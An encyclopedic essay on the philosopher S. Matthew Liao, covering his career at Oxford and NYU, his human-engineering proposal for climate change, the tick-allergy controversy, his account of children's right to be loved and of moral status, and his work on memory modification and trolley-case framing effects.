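# S. Matthew Liao: career and main works, from Oxford philosophy to NYU's Center for Bioethics

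## Education, academic posts and public profile

S. Matthew Liao (born 1972) is a Taiwanese-American philosopher who holds the Arthur Zitrin chair in bioethics at New York University (NYU) and directs its Center for Bioethics. His academic work covers human rights, moral status, the neuroscience of morality and the ethics of artificial intelligence. The wider public mostly knows him for "human engineering", the proposal that people might alter their own biology to help limit climate change. *Matthew Liao*, a profile from the Australian organisation The Ethics Centre, describes this as his best-known work.

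Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine, public health and the life sciences raise. Neuroethics is the study of those that brain science and its technologies raise, and of what we can learn about morality from brain science. Much of Liao's writing in both fields depends on an older dispute in moral theory between consequentialism, the view that only an act's outcomes make it right or wrong, and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Liao leans towards deontology. For example, he has defended the principle that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

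### From Princeton to NYU

Liao took a degree in politics at Princeton in 1994 and then moved to philosophy at Oxford, where he finished his doctorate in 2001 with a thesis on whether children have a right to be loved. He taught at Oxford until 2003, then returned to Princeton for 2003–2004 as the Harold T. Shapiro Research Fellow in the University Center for Human Values. From 2004 to 2006 he was a Greenwall Research Fellow at Johns Hopkins, with a visiting post at Georgetown's Kennedy Institute of Ethics. From 2006 to 2009 he was deputy director of the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and a James Martin Senior Research Fellow. The dates of the research posts from 2003 to 2009 are in *Matthew Liao*, a copy of an older NYU biography on the media archive Grabien.

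He joined NYU in 2009, but the dates of his promotions there are less certain. His NYU faculty page, *S. Matthew Liao*, gives his two current titles, director of the Center and Arthur Zitrin Professor, without start dates. LittleSis, a public database of influential people, lists him as director of the bioethics program from January 2012 and as both director of the Center and Zitrin Professor from September 2016. The 2012 date fits the older biography, which lists him as director of the master's program, associate director of the Center and clinical associate professor. The 2016 date is too late, at least for the directorship, because Cavalier (2016) already called him director on 27 May 2016 in *Director S. Matthew Liao @ Salon*, a notice on the Center's website. He may have taken the chair at the same time as the directorship or a few months later.

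The Center's master's degree in bioethics belongs to NYU's College of Global Public Health, and the Center also offers an undergraduate minor, combined BA–MA and MD–MA routes and an advanced certificate in public health. Despite the public health setting, the emphasis is more on philosophy than on hospital practice. The Center runs a yearly workshop in philosophical bioethics, and Liao regularly teaches normative theory (how to determine whether an act is right or wrong) and neuroethics, including the ethics of erasing traumatic memories, of drugs that enhance mood or cognition, and of "mind-reading" technologies. His research there, much of it co-authored, ranges from reproductive genetics and public health to AI in medicine. NYU describes his conception of bioethics as broad and inclusive of environmental ethics, which partly explains why he has written about carbon emissions.

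Liao founded Ethics Etc, a group blog on contemporary moral philosophy, in May 2007. He is editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, a peer-reviewed journal of moral, political and legal philosophy. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, elected him a fellow in 2019. He gave a TED talk in New York in 2013 and a TEDx talk in 2015 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, on altering memories. Colossal, the company trying to revive extinct animals, lists him on its team page, but his entry, *Matthew Liao, Ph.D*, is an academic biography with no role at the company listed.

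### "Human Engineering and Climate Change"

The paper that made Liao widely known appeared in *Ethics, Policy & Environment* in 2012. He wrote it with Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, who were both at Oxford. The work probably goes back to his own years there, since a footnote in the preprint dates a web search to 10 November 2008.

In *Human Engineering and Climate Change* (2012), Liao, Sandberg and Roache define human engineering as biomedical changes to people that make them better at limiting climate change or living with it. They want it considered alongside the other options but explicitly decline to argue that anyone ought to adopt it, so their thesis is more modest than its reputation. They intend it to be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks or sponsored health care.

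The argument starts from the shortcomings of the other options. Driving less and recycling more are easy, but many people lack the motivation, and even universal adoption might not cut emissions enough. Carbon taxes and emissions trading need international agreements that governments have struggled to reach, and one assessment cited in the paper found that the Kyoto Protocol had produced no demonstrable reduction. Demand for petrol and electricity also responds only weakly to price, while the world must cut carbon emissions by at least 70 percent, according to another cited estimate. Geoengineering, the large-scale manipulation of the environment through methods such as mirrors in space or iron fertilisation of the oceans, could in theory be powerful enough, but nobody knows how to do much of it without serious risk to the planet and later generations.

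They argue that if experts are right to take geoengineering seriously, then behavioural and market measures must be inadequate on their own, and we should also take seriously any less risky option that might help. Human engineering, they say, relies on techniques that clinics already use, and its risks fall on individuals rather than the whole planet. It could also make behavioural and market measures work better by helping people do what they already want to do.

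I think both steps are weaker than they look at first.

 

Someone might study geoengineering in case ordinary measures fail, without believing they are bound to fail. The comparison of risks is also lopsided. A drug taken by one volunteer doesn't endanger the planet, partly because it is too small an intervention to help the planet either. Affecting emissions would take millions of volunteers, and at that scale the side effects would add up too.

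The most direct proposal is to induce an intolerance to red meat. Liao and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that livestock accounted for 18 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, and a calculation that cutting red meat by 21 to 24 percent would reduce emissions as much as producing all food locally. Many people would like to give up red meat but lack the willpower. Liao and colleagues consider adding an emetic to meat, but drop the idea because hardly anyone would choose it. They prefer to prime the immune system against common bovine proteins so that beef causes mild discomfort, much as milk does in people who tolerate it badly. They imagine doing this with a skin patch similar to a nicotine patch.

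The second proposal is to make people smaller, because larger bodies need more food, fabric and fuel to transport them. By the paper's calculation, reducing average height in the United States by 15 cm would reduce body mass by 23 percent in men and 25 percent in women, and metabolic rate by 15 and 18 percent. These figures assume that weight rises with the cube of height. Among adults it rises closer to the square, which is why the body mass index divides by height squared, and mass would then fall by about 16 to 18 percent. Parents could have smaller children through embryo selection, in which a clinic tests IVF embryos before choosing which to implant, or through hormone treatment that ends growth early. A more speculative option is a drug that lowers birth weight.

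The other two proposals are indirect. One is to lower birth rates through cognitive enhancement. It rests on findings that women with more education tend to have smaller families and that American women with low cognitive ability are more likely to have a child before 18. (The second finding concerns when women have children, not how many.) The other proposal is to use drugs to increase altruism and empathy, so that people cooperate more readily on problems that no individual can solve. The evidence for this is mostly from laboratory games, in which subjects who received the hormone oxytocin shared more money with strangers.

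Liao and colleagues also argue that the technology could increase liberty. If a government gave each family a fixed emissions allowance, a family able to have smaller children could have more of them within that allowance.

### Objections and replies

Liao and his co-authors anticipate many of the objections. They concede that human engineering carries real safety risks, including hormonal imbalance in children and, with oxytocin, a tendency to keep trusting people after a betrayal. But they argue that these risks should be weighed against those of inadequate action on the climate, and that societies already accept population-wide interventions such as vaccination and water fluoridation. The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that enhancement expresses a drive to remake nature for our own purposes. Liao and his co-authors reply that human engineering could reduce human interference with nature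 overall, and that its purpose is partly to protect other people and animals.

Their reply about children is less convincing, because a child who is made shorter has not volunteered, unlike an adult who puts on a patch. They suggest that parents might have a right to use even a controversial method if it would on the whole promote the child's well-being. But they also cite research linking height to career success and attractiveness, and the climate benefit of one small child goes almost entirely to other people, so it is hard to see how shortening a child would usually pass their test. They say they lack the space for a full treatment.

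They treat fairness just as briefly. Poorer people tend to be shorter already, and would find a cash incentive to have smaller children harder to refuse. Liao and his co-authors propose withholding the incentive from anyone whose expected height falls below a sufficient minimum. This protects against extreme shortness but leaves the pressure on poor families above that minimum.

Liao and his co-authors admit that they invited the objection that the whole idea is preposterous. They ask readers to imagine pre-industrial ancestors choosing between three worlds: nine billion mostly smaller people living sustainably, nine billion unmodified people living unsustainably, and six billion unmodified people living sustainably. They think the ancestors might well pick the first, because more people get to live in a sustainable world. This argument depends on counting extra lives as a gain, which many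 philosophers dispute.

Other philosophers challenged the point about choice. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* argues that a voluntary scheme will be either unjust or ineffective, and that only compulsion, which Liao and colleagues reject, would avoid both. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by leaving the sacrifice to others, but everyone loses if all do so. This objection seems to be the most serious one for Liao and colleagues, since they themselves attribute environmental problems to individuals' failure to cooperate. Their best answer is probably to point to the modifications that people would want anyway. *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change* develops that answer. It accepts that the original argument is plausible but offers a stronger one, that an enhancement that served people's own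 interests would align those interests with what the climate needs. *On the limited appeal of human engineering* is more critical, at least about height. It argues that all methods of reducing height appear to have highly undesirable consequences, and that Liao and colleagues supply no ethical framework for balancing these against the harms of climate change.

Popular reaction was harsher. Mitchell (2012), a board member of a bioethics campaign group, summarised the argument as saying that we should alter the human species because geoengineering might be too risky, which omits the paper's disclaimer. Sandberg responded to the online critics that March. In remarks that the unfriendly blog New Nostradamus of the North (2012) reproduced, he said that human engineering was unlikely to fix climate change on its own and that the methods were "all too weak, indirect and slow". This is franker than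 the paper, which describes human engineering as a potentially effective means of tackling climate change, though also as something to use alongside other measures. Liao again proposed exploring the idea in a later chapter he wrote alone, *Tackling Climate Change Through Human Engineering*.

### The remark about ticks

On 4 June 2016 Liao joined the geneticist George Church, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy and the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick in a public discussion in New York on altering the human genome (World Science Festival, *Life in Our Image*, 2016). *Scientists discussed editing the human genome* (2023), a post on the conspiracy blog Prophecy Update, transcribes his comments about meat and places them 27 minutes 40 seconds into the recording. The exact wording therefore depends on a hostile source, although Liao has since acknowledged making the comments.

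According to that transcript, he said that people eat too much meat and that some, himself included, would like to stop but are too weak-willed. He suggested that human engineering might make us intolerant to certain bovine proteins. He then cited the lone star tick, whose bite can make a person allergic to meat, and called this "something we can do through human engineering". In the quoted passage, he did not propose releasing ticks or giving anyone an allergy against their will, but he did not say that the measure would be voluntary either. The example was also a poor match for the 2012 proposal, which described a mild intolerance. The tick-borne allergy, alpha-gal syndrome, can cause anaphylaxis, a dangerous whole-body reaction.

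The clip kept circulating for years. The 2023 post presents it as a plot to make the entire population ill without consent. *Does This Bioethicist Want to Make Us All Allergic to Meat?* (2026), an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *American Hunter*, is more careful. It acknowledges that the 2012 paper does not mention the tick and that Liao has framed the idea as a thought experiment, but warns that thought experiments can influence policy.

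By then the remark had become linked to other people's work. In 2025 two ethicists at Western Michigan University's medical school argued in the paper *Beneficial Bloodsucking* that there is an obligation to develop the capacity to spread alpha-gal syndrome and then to spread it. The school defended the paper as a thought experiment that assumes eating meat is wrong. Symonds (2026), in *Controversy over WMed professors' paper on spreading tickborne disease*, reported that the paper had caused a stir on social media and drawn the attention of the fact-checking site Snopes. Sheep Central, a farming news site, connected the paper with Liao's 2013 TED talk.

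Liao has rejected the connection. In an interview for Daily Caller News Foundation's *Could A Tick-Borne Meat Allergy Be A Bioweapon?*, which misstates his first name and title, he said that critics had misread the clip and that he understood their outrage. He called the deliberate spread of the allergy "absolutely outside the mainstream" of medical ethics. He said the threshold for justifying anything both involuntary and irreversible is very high, and he did not think this met it. The same standard poses a problem for one part of the 2012 paper, because a child whose parents used hormones to stop its growth would also have undergone an irreversible change without agreeing to it.

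## Human rights and who holds them, 2001 to 2015

Many international declarations about children include a right to be loved. Liao has spent much of his career arguing that children literally have this right, in his 2001 doctoral thesis, the article *The Right of Children to Be Loved* (2006) and, at greatest length, the book *The Right to Be Loved* (2015). At least one court has acted on a similar idea. *The State's Duty to Ensure Children Are Loved* (Ferracioli, 2014) describes a Brazilian ruling that ordered a father to pay his adult daughter R$200,000 (about US$87,000) for his lack of affection in her childhood, although he had paid child support.

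### The argument for a right to be loved

Liao argues from two premises that children have a human right to be loved. The first is that everyone has a human right to what Liao calls the fundamental conditions for pursuing a good life, which are roughly the things anyone needs to have a decent chance at one. The second is that children need love to develop the capacities that such a life requires, which would make being loved one of those conditions. Liao means a moral right, which can exist whether or not any law recognises it, and a positive right, which obliges other people to provide something as well as to refrain from interfering. He assumes that positive rights exist and doesn't defend the assumption, so a libertarian who denies it has no reason to accept his conclusion.

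Liao uses "love" to mean an emotion as well as a way of behaving. On his view, a parent who feeds, holds and teaches a child but only pretends to love it has not met the obligation. This makes the second premise much harder to establish than the claim that children need care, which hardly anyone disputes.

Liao draws his evidence from developmental psychology. According to Ferracioli's summary of the 2006 article, he relies on studies finding that children who received adequate care but no love fell ill more often, learned less well, paid less and less attention to their surroundings and failed to thrive physically and emotionally. Perring (2019), reviewing *The Right to Be Loved*, writes that Liao stresses how love helps children to trust other people, think well of themselves and be motivated to obey commands.

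An early study of this kind is by René Spitz, an Austrian psychoanalyst working in the 1940s. Orphanages had long had alarming death rates. Doctors blamed infection, and staff tried to isolate the infants, for example by hanging sterilised sheets between cribs. Spitz suspected that the infants were suffering from a lack of love, as National Geographic (2013) recounts, and tested the idea by comparing groups of infants. Such comparisons can cast doubt on infection as the whole explanation, but they are much weaker evidence about love as an emotion. Perring notes that experiments may be unable to show whether carers act from love or from duty, guilt or custom.

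The political theorist Mhairi Cowden pressed this point against Liao in 2012. She reviewed the psychological literature he had cited and concluded that infants suffer from how adults treat them, regardless of what the adults feel. According to Ferracioli, Cowden attributes the damage to losing an adult the child had bonded with, never having had anyone to bond with, or sensory deprivation. On this account, a child needs a relationship with an attentive caregiver, and love is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

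In *Why Children Need to Be Loved*, Liao (2012) replied that her arguments fail and offered further evidence that children need love. The 2006 article already contained one answer to her, which was that people can usually pretend to love a child only for a short time before the child notices. This is plausible, but it changes the reason love is necessary. Children would need love because almost nothing else keeps an adult attentive for years, and the emotion itself may add nothing more. If someone could provide the same devotion from a sense of duty, the child would lack nothing that the studies measured. The evidence therefore supports a right to stable, attentive care more firmly than a right to love.

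Ferracioli accepts Liao's conclusion but doesn't want it to depend on the outcome of this dispute. She argues that people who love a child treat its interests almost as their own, and so make sacrifices for it that morality doesn't require. She adds that a loving relationship gives a child's life much of its meaning. Liao could easily adopt this argument, because he counts deep personal relationships with one's parents among the activities that make up a good life.

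### Can anyone have a duty to love?

A right to be loved requires somebody to have a duty to love. But people can only have duties to do what they are able to do, and they don't seem able to love on command, as Kant argued long before Liao's critics did.

Liao replies that we have more control over our emotions than this suggests. Rainbolt (2016), reviewing *The Right to Be Loved*, sets out the methods he has in mind. We can give ourselves reasons to feel something, as when a person in a bad mood on the day of a friend's wedding reflects that gloom would spoil the occasion. We can examine where a feeling comes from, so that contempt fades once we see that it began as jealousy. And we can put ourselves in situations that tend to produce the emotion, as people do when they play music to cheer themselves up. Liao doesn't claim that any of this always works. He thinks a duty requires only that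 we can often succeed. (He has also considered drugs that would induce parental love.)

Rainbolt grants that some emotions respond to such methods but doubts that love is among them. As evidence, he reports that he could not love his sons until they were four or five months old, felt horrible guilt about it, and tried all of Liao's techniques without success. One father's experience can't settle how common this is, but it shows that a conscientious parent can fail. The duty could be saved by requiring only that parents sincerely try, but because rights and duties have to match, the child would then have a right only to the attempt, and a child whose parents tried and failed would have no complaint.

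Ferracioli avoids the difficulty of requiring anyone to feel love on demand by giving the primary duty to the state, which can shape adoption, parenting and procreation policy so that children are likely to find someone who loves them.

### Who owes it, and what follows for adoption

In the book, Liao argues that everyone who is able and suitably placed has a duty to love every child. Biological parents normally have the primary duty to love their own children, and everyone else has an associate duty to help them do it. Rainbolt observes that this division makes the view more plausible but less striking, since it means most people do not owe most children any feelings. Liao also limits the duty. As Perring explains, people have rights to pursue good lives of their own, so those who would find the full duty too burdensome may fulfil part of it or contribute in a less demanding way.

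The last two chapters of the book concern children whose parents are inadequate or absent. Liao rejects the proposal that people should need a licence to become parents, mainly because he thinks there is a right to have children. He also thinks we have a duty to adopt children who lack adequate parents, and that governments should make adoption easier.

There is some tension between these positions. Liao counts biological parenting, but not adoptive parenting, as one of the basic activities of a good human life. He argues that a biological parent creates a new rightholder, does so with his or her own genetic material, and can watch it develop. Rainbolt replies that adopting an orphan who faces extreme poverty has comparable features, since the parent saves a rightholder from massive violations of its rights and also gets to watch it grow. He sees no clear reason why only biological parenting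 should qualify. If it alone does, and duties must leave room for basic activities, a couple who would rather have a biological child seem to have a ready excuse not to adopt.

### The fundamental conditions approach

Liao states the theory behind the first premise most fully in *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life* (2014). This is his chapter for *Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), which he edited with Rowan Cruft and Massimo Renzo. The fundamental conditions approach is meant to determine which claimed human rights are genuine.

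For Liao, a good life is one spent pursuing basic activities, which are activities important to human beings as human beings. His examples are deep personal relationships, knowledge, active pleasures such as play and creative work, and passive pleasures such as enjoying beauty. Sunbathing is not a basic activity, and neither is being a professional philosopher, although he says that being one is very important to his own life. A good life needs only some of the basic activities and is closer to a minimally decent life than to an excellent one, so it does not require feats such as climbing Everest.

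The fundamental conditions are what people need as human beings for these activities, regardless of what else they need as individuals. Liao divides them into goods such as food, water and air, capacities such as thinking and choosing freely, and options such as the chance to interact with others or acquire further knowledge. He argues that anyone who attaches great importance to an end must attach the same importance to the essential means, just as someone who cares about making a cake must care about the flour. Pursuing a good life is of fundamental importance to human beings, so the conditions for it are too. Because rights offer powerful protection, he concludes that it is reasonable for human beings to have rights to these conditions.

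Liao tests the approach on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The rights to life, liberty and security easily qualify as human rights. So do the rights to a fair trial and to be presumed innocent, because people who pursue good lives come into conflict and need an assurance of fair treatment. The right to paid holidays in Article 24 does not qualify, because although everyone needs some leisure, people can pursue the basic activities without being paid for their time off. Liao says that someone too poor to take unpaid leave has a human right to welfare assistance, and that a country may still have good reasons to make paid holidays a legal right.

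The weak point is the phrase "as human beings". Liao suggests that activities are basic if a life containing none of them could not be good. Rainbolt points out that anything added to the list would pass this test. A life with no relationships, knowledge, pleasures or sunbathing would not be good, so sunbathing would count as basic. Taking the shortest list that works does not help, because then any single item would be enough, and a life of knowledge and enormous suffering would count as good. Without a better test, Liao's verdicts rest mostly on his own sense of what matters in any human life, which is widely shared for friendship and knowledge but less so for having genetically related children.

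### Griffin's agency and Nussbaum's capabilities

The philosopher James Griffin, Liao's closest rival, holds that human rights protect our agency, our ability to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. He and Liao agree about many rights. Liao thinks their theories differ on torture, because Griffin has to explain why torture is wrong entirely by its effect on the victim's will, when surely the pain matters too.

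Griffin gives two examples to support his view. A callous spouse may, over the years, cause more suffering than a short spell of torture would, without violating a human right. An interrogator who uses a truth drug does violate a human right, though he causes no pain. Liao answers that the victim of a callous spouse can usually leave, unlike a prisoner in a torture chamber. He answers the truth drug example with a case in which someone pays you to eat large worms that you had resolved not to eat. Your will gives way, but nobody has violated your human rights. He adds the case of a torturer who inflicts extreme pain for its own sake, not to get information or a confession.

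I find the last case less decisive than Liao does. Extreme pain makes it almost impossible to think, choose or act, whatever the torturer's purpose, so Griffin can still say that it attacks agency. But Liao's broader point still holds. It is odd to have to appeal to agency to explain why torture is wrong, when freedom from great pain is itself something every human being needs.

Griffin worries that adding such things would give us rights to everything that makes life go well. Liao replies that the word "fundamental" prevents this. A keen sailor may need a yacht to have a good life, but human beings as such do not. Griffin needs a similar restriction, since nobody has a human right to lessons in sailing a yacht, even if learning to do so is part of the life they have chosen.

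Martha Nussbaum grounds human rights in capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, as distinct from functionings, the things people actually do or are. A robbery victim and a charitable donor both hand over money, but only the donor has the capability to refuse. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, and argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires enough of each.

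Liao objects that many human rights are not opportunities that we may decline. Nobody can choose to lack recognition as a person before the law, or to be presumed guilty. Nussbaum concedes that governments should guarantee dignity itself and not merely offer it. Liao replies that this exception covers at least five articles of the Universal Declaration. Children's rights raise a similar problem for Nussbaum, because children have a right to education and health care themselves, not just to the opportunity for them. She answers that these functionings help children develop adult capabilities. Liao points out that some children, such as those with terminal cancer, will never become adults but still have these rights.

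The same example is awkward for Liao. If children have a right to be loved because love helps them develop the capacities for a good life later, a dying child seems to have no such right. His best answer is that children already pursue basic activities through play and their relationships with their parents. But this brings him close to Ferracioli's position and makes the long-term developmental evidence less important than he supposed.

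### Reconciling the political conceptions

Griffin, Nussbaum and Liao all hold that we have human rights simply because we are human, which Liao calls a naturalistic conception. John Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz begin with what human rights do in international politics. For Rawls and Raz, human rights limit a state's freedom to run its own affairs. Beitz gives them a broader role that includes assistance and pressure for reform as well as interference.

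Liao and Etinson (2012), in *Political and Naturalistic Conceptions of Human Rights*, argue that the two conceptions are closer than their proponents think, and Liao repeats much of the case in his 2014 chapter. One complaint against naturalistic theories is that they make human rights timeless. Raz, for example, asks whether it makes sense to say that Stone Age cave dwellers had a right to free elementary education. Liao replies by distinguishing the aim of a right from its object, which is the means of achieving that aim. The aim of the right to education is that people acquire the knowledge they need to function in their circumstances, and this applied to cave dwellers as much as to us. For them the object might have been instruction in hunting and gathering. Liao also argues against Raz by pointing to the more than one hundred tribes that have no contact with the outside world today.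 If rights that presuppose modern institutions don't extend to these tribes, Raz can't also say that everyone now alive has the same human rights.

On the rest of the disagreement, Liao and Etinson think the two camps are mostly answering different questions. Naturalistic theories explain why we have human rights, while political theories explain who must protect them. Both sides can accept that, in modern conditions, this duty falls first on the state and the international community. Political theories also need help specifying the content of human rights, which a theory like Liao's could provide. Beitz, for example, says that human rights protect urgent individual interests, but this leaves open which interests are urgent.

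Rainbolt found the corresponding pages of the book a "convincing refutation" of the political conceptions, which is a stronger claim than the reconciliation Liao and Etinson describe. That reconciliation may not extend to the right Liao favours most, a child's right to be loved. On Raz's test, something is a human right only if states lose their immunity from outside interference when they fail to respect it. Few people would accept foreign interference in a country because parents there were unloving. So a follower of Raz could agree with everything Liao says about children's needs and still deny that they have a human right to be loved.

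### Who holds rights

None of this explains why infants have rights. They can't reason about right and wrong, and some severely disabled people never will. In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2010) argues that philosophers tend to face an unattractive choice between accepting that some human beings are not rightholders and favouring our own species without sufficient justification, which Peter Singer calls speciesism.

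Liao instead argues that a being is a rightholder if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes from which the ability to act on moral reasons develops. These genes must be active and working together in the right way, but the being need not be a moral agent or even have the potential to become one. Liao refers to genes for convenience, and any physical basis that served the same function would qualify, a point he later applied to AI. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a being that doesn't meet it might have rights on other grounds, such as sentience.

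He says this avoids speciesism because the test is a physical property that members of any species could have. In *Asking S. Matthew Liao Anything*, an interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he says that chimpanzees would be rightholders if we found that they had the genetic basis for moral agency. He had cited reports of chimpanzees saving animals of other species as evidence of something close to morality. A member of the public directed him to a book by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, which argues that morality is a human innovation, and Liao said he wanted to look into it. Under his theory, the standing of chimpanzees depends on evidence of this kind, whereas nearly every human being already qualifies.

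Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, objects that the account leaves out some human beings. He imagines a girl, Betsy, whose genetic damage means that she will never be a moral agent. Her doctors first say that the damage only stops her moral agency from developing and leaves its genetic basis intact. Months later they discover that the test results were mixed up and that she lacks one of the relevant genes. Her parents learn that she may not be a rightholder after all, although her mind and behaviour have not changed. Grau asks how her moral status could depend on a genetic difference that seems to matter so little.

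In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) doubts that any real child lacks the genetic basis for moral agency, as Betsy does in the example. Many single-gene disorders harm the brain through a build-up of amino acids, which an early change of diet can often prevent, and he takes this as a sign that the basis for moral agency was intact. He adds that a being who truly lacked that basis might not be human, and that even if she were, she could have rights on other grounds. Liao then applies a similar example to the view Grau prefers, which grounds moral status in membership of the human species. If doctors discovered that another child, Carin, lacked a gene required for being human, her parents would receive the same kind of telephone call as Betsy's.

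This is a fair reply to Grau but not to everyone. Liao says that a theory based on sentience would face the same problem, since doctors might discover that a child who seemed sentient was not. But that discovery would mean the child couldn't suffer or enjoy anything. Parents could see why that mattered, whereas Betsy's parents can't see why the missing gene does.

Grau also thinks the account grants rights too widely. Liao had discussed a cabbage with the genes for moral agency integrated into it. Grau imagines that this cabbage is then damaged so that it can never think or feel, and adds a lawnmower with equivalent hardware and software and similar damage. On Liao's account, both would have rights and should apparently take priority over a turtle or a great ape. Liao answers that a cabbage altered so deeply would no longer be a cabbage, and that the damage confuses the issue by drawing on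 people's doubts about anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain. He sees nothing strange in ranking such a being above a turtle if it is undamaged. But the damage can't be set aside so easily, because Liao's account is distinctive in giving rights to beings who will never be able to use their moral capacities.

Grau's last objection is that the genes seem valuable only for what they normally produce. Liao declines to say what kind of value they have, because he suspects that no account of rightholding has a defence that isn't circular. But he points out that things with only instrumental value, such as water, can matter a great deal, and that something can be valuable both as a means and in itself, like a game of tennis. The water example seems to help Grau more than Liao. Water matters because it keeps us alive, so it would not matter in that way to someone it could no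 longer help, and the same is true of genes that can never produce moral agency in a particular infant.

Rainbolt raises a different problem. A human zygote, the single cell formed at conception, already has the genetic basis for moral agency, so Liao's view implies that abortion violates a right. That alone would not make abortion wrong, because some rights violations are justified. But Liao's view also seems to imply that zygotes have a right to be loved. Liao could probably deny this, since a single cell does not benefit from love or yet need it, but he would have a harder time denying zygotes a right to life on the same grounds.

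## From the neuroscience of morality to the moral status of AI, 2008 to 2022

While Liao was developing his case for a child's right to be loved, he also wrote about drugs that change what people remember and feel. In 2011 he brought the two interests together by considering whether parents who don't love their children should take a pill to change that.

### Dulling memories and inducing love

In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) considered when people may use techniques that modify memory. One such technique uses propranolol, which doctors usually prescribe for high blood pressure and heart problems. The drug can reduce the emotional strength of a memory, so that the brain stores it less firmly. This makes it a possible treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people may relive a terrible event for years.

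The main reason in favour of modifying memories is to relieve suffering. Among the considerations against it, Liao and Sandberg discuss truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. For example, someone who dulls the memory of an assault might come to believe that it was less serious than it was. A careless driver who has killed a pedestrian ought to feel remorse, and a witness may owe it to the victim to remember clearly until the trial. Liao has raised a similar worry about soldiers, whose consciences might weaken if killing stopped disturbing them.

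Liao and Sandberg conclude that individuals should decide whether to modify their memories, provided that doing so doesn't harm other people, or themselves in certain ways, and that they have no prima facie duty to keep the memory (a duty that holds unless something weightier overrides it). This is less permissive than it sounds, because the conditions cover most of the concerns. The soldier's treatment may endanger others, and the witness has a duty to remember. But the conclusion does rule out a general ban based on the idea that people should leave their memories alone.

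Later writers have concentrated on identity. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, starts from the idea that memories tell us how we became who we are. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, argues that people who alter their memories without considering their social lives risk losing the ability to construct and maintain an identity autonomously. Liao and Sandberg could count this as a way of harming oneself. Someone deciding alone and in distress could easily miss this harm, which supports requiring good advice before treatment, even if the patient makes the final choice.

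Liao brought the subject to a wider audience in his 2015 TEDxCERN talk, where, according to NYU, he discussed whether it is ethical to erase certain aspects of one's memories and how doing so might affect one's identity. He told the Blog of the APA that people who had seen the talk later asked him whether we might have a duty to remember. That question is probably hardest to answer for people such as survivors of an atrocity, who may have the most to gain from forgetting but whose testimony others need.

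In *Parental Love Pills* (2011), Liao considers drugs that might let parents induce loving behaviour, attitudes and emotions in themselves. The obvious worry is that love induced by a pill may seem inauthentic, more a product of the drug than the parent's own. Liao holds that a child has a right to the real emotion, which an imitation would not satisfy.

In reply, he points to the ordinary methods he had already recommended to parents, such as spending more time with the child or thinking through the reasons for their antipathy. These are also deliberate attempts to produce a feeling, and nobody thinks the resulting love is fake. Liao and the philosopher David Wasserman had earlier concluded that a drug-induced emotion might well satisfy reasonable conditions for authenticity. *The Pharmacological Induction of Emotions* (2008), a blog post responding to them, argued that how someone induces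 an emotion matters more than whether it is authentic, and that we have no reason to reject some inauthentic emotions.

The drug is most comparable to ordinary methods if it makes a parent more responsive to the child. A parent who spends more time with a daughter comes to love her partly by noticing what she is like. A pill that produced the same warmth towards any child in the room would lack this response to the particular child. Liao also considers whether taking the pill would be narcissistic, or would mean treating oneself as a mere instrument.

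A safe and effective pill would also weaken the excuse that love is beyond a parent's control, even for someone like Rainbolt, for whom Liao's other techniques failed. Liao thinks parents who have exhausted other means may have a duty to take it. No such pill exists, so for now the argument helps only against the objection that a duty to love is impossible in principle.

### Can experiments discredit a moral intuition?

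Moral philosophers often test principles against imaginary cases. In the best-known ones, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert the trolley onto a second track, where it will kill one bystander. In Push, someone can save the five only by moving a bystander into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but find it harder to accept moving the bystander.

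One possible explanation is the Doctrine of Double Effect, according to which causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. The bystander's death is a side effect in Switch but is usually considered a means in Push.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case challenges this doctrine. The second track now loops back towards the five, so a diverted trolley will still kill them unless the bystander's body stops it. Thomson thought diverting the trolley was still permissible, since a little extra track could hardly make the difference. But in Loop the rescue depends on hitting the bystander, so using someone as a means can seemingly be permissible.

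In *Putting the trolley in order* (2012), Liao, Alex Wiegmann, Joshua Alexander and Gerard Vong tested whether people's reactions to Loop change with the case they read immediately before it. Andow (2019) reports in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* that more participants agreed that diverting the trolley in Loop was permissible after reading Switch than after reading Push. The facts of Loop were the same for everyone, so the preceding case should not have mattered. Liao and his co-authors conclude that this undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence, and therefore the arguments of philosophers who rely on them.

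The result helps Liao, who defends a related principle about intentions. But the problem is hard to limit to Loop. Andow notes that several studies have found a similar effect for Switch, which gets lower ratings when it comes after Push. This matters because defenders of double effect need the usual verdict on Switch. Philosophical training doesn't seem to reduce the effect much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that the order of cases shifted professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's.

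One response is to rely less on verdicts about whole cases and more on judgments about what counts for or against an act. Someone might waver over Loop and still be sure that killing a bystander counts against diverting the trolley. Andow tested judgments of this kind. In an experiment with 199 people, answers did not detectably differ depending on whether the person acting was "you" or a stranger called Abigail. However, about a quarter of participants did not agree that causing the bystander's death counted against the act. In a second experiment, with 204 people, 20 percent gave inconsistent answers across two cases about whether saving the five counted in favour of the act. Andow thinks the results as a whole shift the burden of proof onto the sceptics but don't support a strident defence of intuition.

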